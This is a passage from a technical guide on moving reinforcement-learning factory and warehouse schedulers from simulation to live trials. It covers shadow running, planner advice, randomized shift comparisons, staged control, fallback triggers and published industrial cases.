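If the simulator gives an average of 5 hours for this policy, and there are enough records to rule out chance, the simulator is wrong, whatever the foreman's reasons were. If it gives 2 hours, it may be right, but the true average could be well above 2 if the foreman put rush jobs first only on quiet days.

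The width of this interval is 1 − p of the possible range, where p is how often the site took the action. For a sequence of decisions, p is the chance that the site made all of them. Suppose the present controller has a 90% chance of agreeing with the learned scheduler on each decision, independently of the others. The chance that they agree on 20 decisions in a row is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the interval covers 88% of the possible range. For an action or sequence the site has never taken, the interval covers the whole range, and the records can't contradict any prediction.

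Cornish and colleagues narrow the interval by looking at situations in which the action was common. For example, the tester might consider only days that began with at least five rush jobs. If the foreman put the rush jobs first on 95% of those days, the interval would cover 5% of the range. This makes errors easier to catch in familiar situations but doesn't help with new ones.

A site can get better evidence by making some choices at random. When two jobs are about equally urgent, the foreman could toss a coin and record the result. The foreman's private reasons then no longer affect which job goes first, so the tester can compare the outcomes directly. This works only for choices the site is willing to leave to chance, which probably don't include how to handle a queue of 40 jobs.

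The tester can also measure how often the learned scheduler reaches conditions outside the site's records. For each simulated decision, a program checks whether the queue lengths, machine use and age of the oldest job fall within the recorded ranges. It also has to check combinations, since two values may each be ordinary but never have occurred together. A second simulator built from the same records won't help with these conditions.

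If 3% of decisions fall outside the recorded conditions and all of them involve the paint shop, an engineer can check whether 40 jobs would fit there, or the designers can cap the queue at 12 and retrain the scheduler. If 40% of decisions fall outside the recorded conditions, the simulated results depend heavily on conditions that nobody has observed. Shadow running, in which the scheduler's recommendations aren't carried out, won't provide the missing observations either, because the old controller will keep the queue short.

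## Moving from simulation to a limited trial on site

After a scheduler passes its simulation tests, it can take over a site in four steps. It first runs in the background while the existing controller makes the decisions, then advises a planner, then controls one machine group or one shift, and finally controls more of the site.

Few learned schedulers have reached a trial on site. In *Reinforcement learning for autonomous production planning and control*, Mayerhoff and Schmidt (2026) reviewed 196 studies published from 2018 to 2024. About 87% used only simulation with synthetic data, 10% added real industrial data, and 3% connected the trained policy to physical test equipment. Mayerhoff and Schmidt found no learned policy that had controlled a live production system on its own for a sustained period.

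*Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a review whose literature search runs to August 2026, lists four learned schedulers in routine use. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to. Three of the four schedulers would probably fail the stricter test of autonomous control, because people approve the schedule in two cases and a fixed rule chooses between a learned schedule and a conventional one in the third. The fourth, at the chip maker Micron, reportedly became autonomous, but the source is a two-page conference abstract without readable effect sizes. Neither review can show how many companies use such schedulers without publishing anything.

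The obstacles are mostly practical. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 review of chip-plant dispatching by Stöckermann and colleagues lists validation, the move from simulator to plant, and monitoring as recurring problems. *Productization of Reinforcement Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Yedidsion, Norman and colleagues, 2025) adds ease of use for operators and connections to older factory software.

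### Four checks before the site acts

Liu and colleagues sort the evidence for carrying out a schedule into feasibility, performance, applicability and recovery. Suppose the scheduler proposes starting job 7 on machine 2. The proposal is feasible if the machine is free and has the right tool. The performance evidence shows whether such choices keep lateness within the site's limit. The test results are applicable only if today's queues, products and data delays resemble those in the tests. Recovery is what the site does if one of these checks fails or the scheduler responds too late.

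Most of the published evidence concerns feasibility and performance, and even that evidence is incomplete. Masks and solvers enforce only the constraints that somebody encoded, and Liu and colleagues found no direct evidence in their representative cases of an independent check on the finished schedule.

They found less evidence on how to detect that a scheduler has left its tested conditions, or how to revalidate it after a change. Evidence on recovery is also scarce. One study included a fallback for inconsistent machine orders, but no test triggered it. At the computer maker Lenovo, planners can correct a schedule and run the scheduler again, but the published account omits how often they do this and whether they finish in time.

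The fallback has to be fast because its decision needs checking too. Suppose a machine needs its next job within 60 seconds. The learned scheduler may take 20 seconds, and each check takes 5. If the scheduler's decision fails the check, a dispatching rule that takes 1 second can give the site a valid decision after 31 seconds, including the second check. A solver that takes 50 seconds would give it one after 80, when the machine has been idle for 20 seconds.

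### Shadow running

In shadow running, the scheduler receives live data and records its choices, but the site follows the existing controller. This shows whether the scheduler gets the data it needs, responds in time, and proposes jobs that the site could start. If 12 of a day's 480 proposals are for jobs on quality hold, the designers have found a constraint missing from the simulator without losing any work.

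Shadow running can't show the effects of the learned scheduler's decisions, because the existing controller still decides which jobs run. In the earlier example of one ten-hour job and a stream of twenty one-hour jobs, suppose the existing controller runs the ten-hour job first. The learned scheduler would have chosen a short job at hour 0, so the two disagree on that decision. Once the long job has run, only short jobs are waiting, and the two agree on the remaining twenty decisions. The shadow log shows 95% agreement and a longest wait of ten hours. If the learned scheduler had been in control, the long job would have waited twenty hours.

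A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence. If a site makes twenty decisions an hour and the two controllers agree on 95% of them, the first disagreement comes after about an hour on average. From then on, the learned scheduler is making decisions for a queue that its own earlier decisions would probably not have produced.

To fill part of this gap, the tester can copy the live state of the site into the simulator and run the learned scheduler forward from there. Konstantelos, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Fab-Wide Scheduling of Semiconductor Plants*, did this with twelve-hour snapshots during a trial at a Seagate plant in Northern Ireland. They point out that every snapshot starts afresh, so the comparison leaves out benefits that build up over time. It would also leave out slow harm, since a policy that would postpone a job for a week can add at most twelve hours to its wait in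 any one snapshot.

### Advice to a planner

When a planner can accept or reject the scheduler's proposals, staff on site see the first real outcomes of its decisions. They also learn the planner's reasons for rejecting proposals, which may include rules that nobody had written down.

Three of the four cases in the review by Liu and colleagues used this arrangement at some stage. At Lenovo, a learned model assigns and orders the work, and planners can fix parts of the schedule by hand before the model replans the rest. Lenovo extended the system to four plants and 43 assembly lines and reported that planning time fell from about six hours to 30 minutes and the backlog fell by 20%. These are before-and-after figures, so other changes at the plants may have contributed.

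At an LG Chem petrochemical plant, a learned policy and a search method prepare candidate schedules, and staff choose which to use. The reported profit gains come from a simulator. At Micron, engineers initially decided each shift whether to follow the system's recommendations.

Planners may follow the scheduler's advice only on quiet days, so good results on those days may not be due to the advice. To avoid this problem, the tester can toss a coin each morning to decide whether the planners see the advice, then compare all the days they saw it, including those when they ignored it, with the days they didn't. This measures the effect of offering advice to these planners, which may be larger or smaller than the effect of letting the scheduler decide alone.

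### Control of one machine group or shift

Once the scheduler controls a machine group, its decisions affect the queue it has to schedule next, so starvation and slow growth in the backlog can appear. The damage stays limited if the group is small and the old controller is ready to take over. The tester also has to monitor the neighbouring groups, since a scheduler can reduce lateness in its own group by sending work to a downstream machine that can't keep up.

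To compare the two controllers fairly, the tester pairs similar shifts and tosses a coin to decide which controller runs which shift. If the difference in tardiness within a pair has a standard deviation of 10 hours, estimating the average difference to within 4 hours with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 10/4)², or about 24 pairs. That is 48 shifts, or 16 days at three shifts a day.

When the two controllers alternate shifts, each shift inherits the last one's backlog, so a bad shift under one controller can count against the other. Longer blocks reduce this problem, but 24 pairs of weeks would take almost a year. A trial with 24 pairs of shifts can compare average performance, but it provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if the learned scheduler completes its 24 shifts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 12% per shift.

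The clearest published case of control over one production step comes from an OLED display factory, where the step was photolithography, which prints the circuit patterns. Liu and colleagues describe the case, drawing on a 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues. A learned scheduler and a rule-based one each prepared a candidate, filters removed unavailable actions, and a fixed selector compared the candidates on performance measures and chose one. The system ran in production for a year, making about 480 decisions a day. The published comparisons cover four consecutive months and report improvements in meeting step targets, in set-ups and in job assignment.

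The learned part determined the schedule only when the selector chose its candidate. The year of use is therefore evidence about the two schedulers together, and what it shows depends heavily on whether the selector chose the learned candidate, say, 90% of the time or 10%.

Such a selector helps protect against an occasional bad schedule. But if its measures share the reward's flaw, it will choose the schedule that exploits that flaw, so it offers little protection against reward hacking. Liu and colleagues also note that choosing between two candidates is part of normal operation and doesn't count as recovery from a failure. The published record contains no complete account of failures, interventions and returns to the old system.

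### Wider control

Widening the scheduler's control adds evidence on how machine groups affect one another and on effects that take weeks to build up. The Seagate trial has the best-documented staged release, though its scheduler had no learned policy. Optimisation solvers and fast heuristics scheduled each group of machines, while a plant-wide simulation-based search adjusted the priority of individual wafers. The trial therefore provides evidence on how to widen control, but not on reinforcement learning.

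Managers could limit the new system by choosing which machine groups received its guidance and by setting how strongly it influenced the local schedulers. They began with small adjustments whose benefit was easy to verify, then increased the strength as operators gained confidence. The trial ran from March to May 2022, and by June the system was operating around the clock.

A learned scheduler could use a similar control. The site might let it replace the baseline's choice only when it predicts a saving of at least two hours, then lower the threshold in stages. The scheduler makes this prediction itself, so the tester should first compare predicted savings with actual ones.

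The measured gains at Seagate depended heavily on the baseline. In the twelve-hour snapshots, the priority-weighted average time wafers took was 9.8% shorter than under first in, first out, but only 1.15% shorter than under a well-performing set of dispatching rules. The lowest-priority wafers took 18% longer than under first in, first out. That trade-off may be reasonable, but the operators should see it.

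Konstantelos and colleagues could not reliably tell how the plant would have performed without the new system. As indirect evidence, they counted the temporary rules that staff switched on and off by hand to control the flow of work. The number fell to fewer than 150 a week. They describe this as a decrease of over 300%, but a count cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the earlier number was several times as high. The drop is encouraging because it happened in the real plant, but a lighter workload could also have contributed.

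### A week in a live warehouse

*SOAR*, the warehouse system whose smoothed reward was discussed in the section on repairs, gave a learned policy much more control. The policy directed 198 robots for seven days in a warehouse that handles more than 13,000 orders a day. It chose which shelf each robot fetched, which workstation the robot took it to and where the robot put it back. Fixed formulas matched orders to shelves, and a separate planner worked out collision-free paths.

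During that week, the researchers ran the warehouse's usual rule-based scheduler and several other methods on the same stream of orders in a detailed simulator that included the real warehouse's control software. They also ran *SOAR* in the simulator, which gives three sets of figures.

| Measure | Usual scheduler, simulated | *SOAR*, simulated | *SOAR*, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves handled per workstation per hour | 41.95 | 43.56 | 43.41 |
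| Average time to complete an order, in seconds | 1,624 | 1,570 | 1,575 |
| Average distance per robot | 29,452 | 28,624 | 29,036 |

The paper calculates its main gains from the first two columns, both of which are simulated. Using the live figures for *SOAR* instead lowers the throughput gain from 3.8% to 3.5% and the saving in distance from 2.8% to 1.4%.

The simulator predicted *SOAR*'s live throughput and order times to within 0.4%. But comparing *SOAR* with the usual scheduler also depends on how well the simulator predicts the usual scheduler, and the published results include no live figures for that. If the simulator overstated the usual scheduler's distance by 1.4%, the saving in distance would disappear, though an error of that size would not eliminate the throughput gain.

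Running the usual scheduler live for part of the trial would have settled this. The warehouse was well suited to such a comparison because its backlog clears during staff breaks every four to six hours, so the two schedulers could have switched at each break without either starting with the other's backlog. Even without that comparison, the week's trial shows that a learned policy can direct a large fleet of robots under real conditions at close to its simulated performance.

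### When to return control to the baseline

At every step after shadow running, the site needs rules for taking control back from the scheduler. The levels below are invented examples for a site that makes twenty decisions an hour and has promised to start every job within twelve hours.

| Trigger | Sample level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog slope | Growth over five days exceeds the limit used in simulation | Baseline takes over the machine group |
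| Longest wait | A job must start within two hours to keep the twelve-hour promise | Baseline chooses until the job has started |
| Override rate | Planners reject 10 or more of the last 80 decisions | Baseline takes over until someone has reviewed the reasons |
| Inputs outside the tested range | Any single decision | Baseline makes that decision |
| Inputs outside the tested range | More than 5% of decisions in a shift | Baseline takes over the machine group |

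The backlog needs to be measured over several days because its slope over one day is mostly noise. Waiting times need an early warning, and the program should calculate the latest safe start from all the waiting jobs together, as in the example with two five-hour jobs.

The override level depends on how often planners normally intervene. If they reject 5% of decisions, and each rejection is independent of the others, they will reject 10 or more out of 80 about 0.65% of the time. A site that checks every four hours would then get a false alarm about once every 25 days. A lower level would catch problems sooner but interrupt the trial more often. A low override rate doesn't prove that the decisions are good, since planners may have stopped checking them.

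The baseline may also have trouble with the queue it takes over from the reinforcement-learning scheduler. In simulation, the tester can switch to the baseline at several hundred random moments and at the worst backlogs, then measure how long it takes to return waits and backlog to normal. A planned handover during a quiet shift then tests the real software and staff. Without this drill, the site's fallback could go untested, as happened in the study where no test triggered the fallback.

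Control shouldn't return to the learned scheduler automatically as soon as the measure improves, because the site could then switch back and forth between the two. Somebody should find the cause first. The trial plan also has to name a person on each shift who may hand control back without asking permission. Liu and colleagues treat the rights to approve a schedule, intervene in it and change the system as separate, and several of the field reports they examined don't identify who held those rights.

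### Returning overrides and failures to the simulator

For each override or trigger, the site saves the data the scheduler received, its choice, the choice the site carried out, the reason and the outcome. The tester then recreates the situation in the simulator.

When the learned scheduler causes trouble in the trial, the tester recreates the situation in the simulator. If the same trouble appears, the simulator was adequate but the earlier tests missed the case. The tester adds the case to the permanent test set, along with variations in queue lengths and durations. If the trouble doesn't appear, the simulator lacks something. For example, planners might reject thirty proposals because an oven needs an hour to cool between two products, and the simulator doesn't include this delay. The designers would then add the cooling time, check the simulator against records from another period, and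 rerun the learned and baseline schedulers.

Planners' overrides can be wrong, so training the scheduler to copy them could teach it the planners' mistakes. When an override reflects a preference, such as finishing a familiar customer's order first, the operators have to decide whether that preference belongs in the true objective. If it does, the tester needs a way to measure it.

The log also understates the harm the learned scheduler would do alone. When a job has waited ten hours and a trigger hands control to the baseline, the log shows a job that started within the promised twelve hours. The tester should count that event as a failure of the learned scheduler, even though the customer noticed nothing. Otherwise, a good fallback would make a bad policy look safe and lead the site to remove the fallback.

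A policy goes back through the simulated tests and then shadow running whenever it is retrained or the site changes, such as when the site gets a new machine, a different product mix or an update to the planning software. Mayerhoff and Schmidt call for set requirements at each step from simulation to live operation, and for automatic checks that the simulator still matches the plant. Until these are in place, a site can keep a written list of changes that require suspending the learned scheduler's control. If a new oven cools in ten minutes, the old policy may still produce feasible schedules, but the evidence that it beats the baseline came from a plant with a slower oven.
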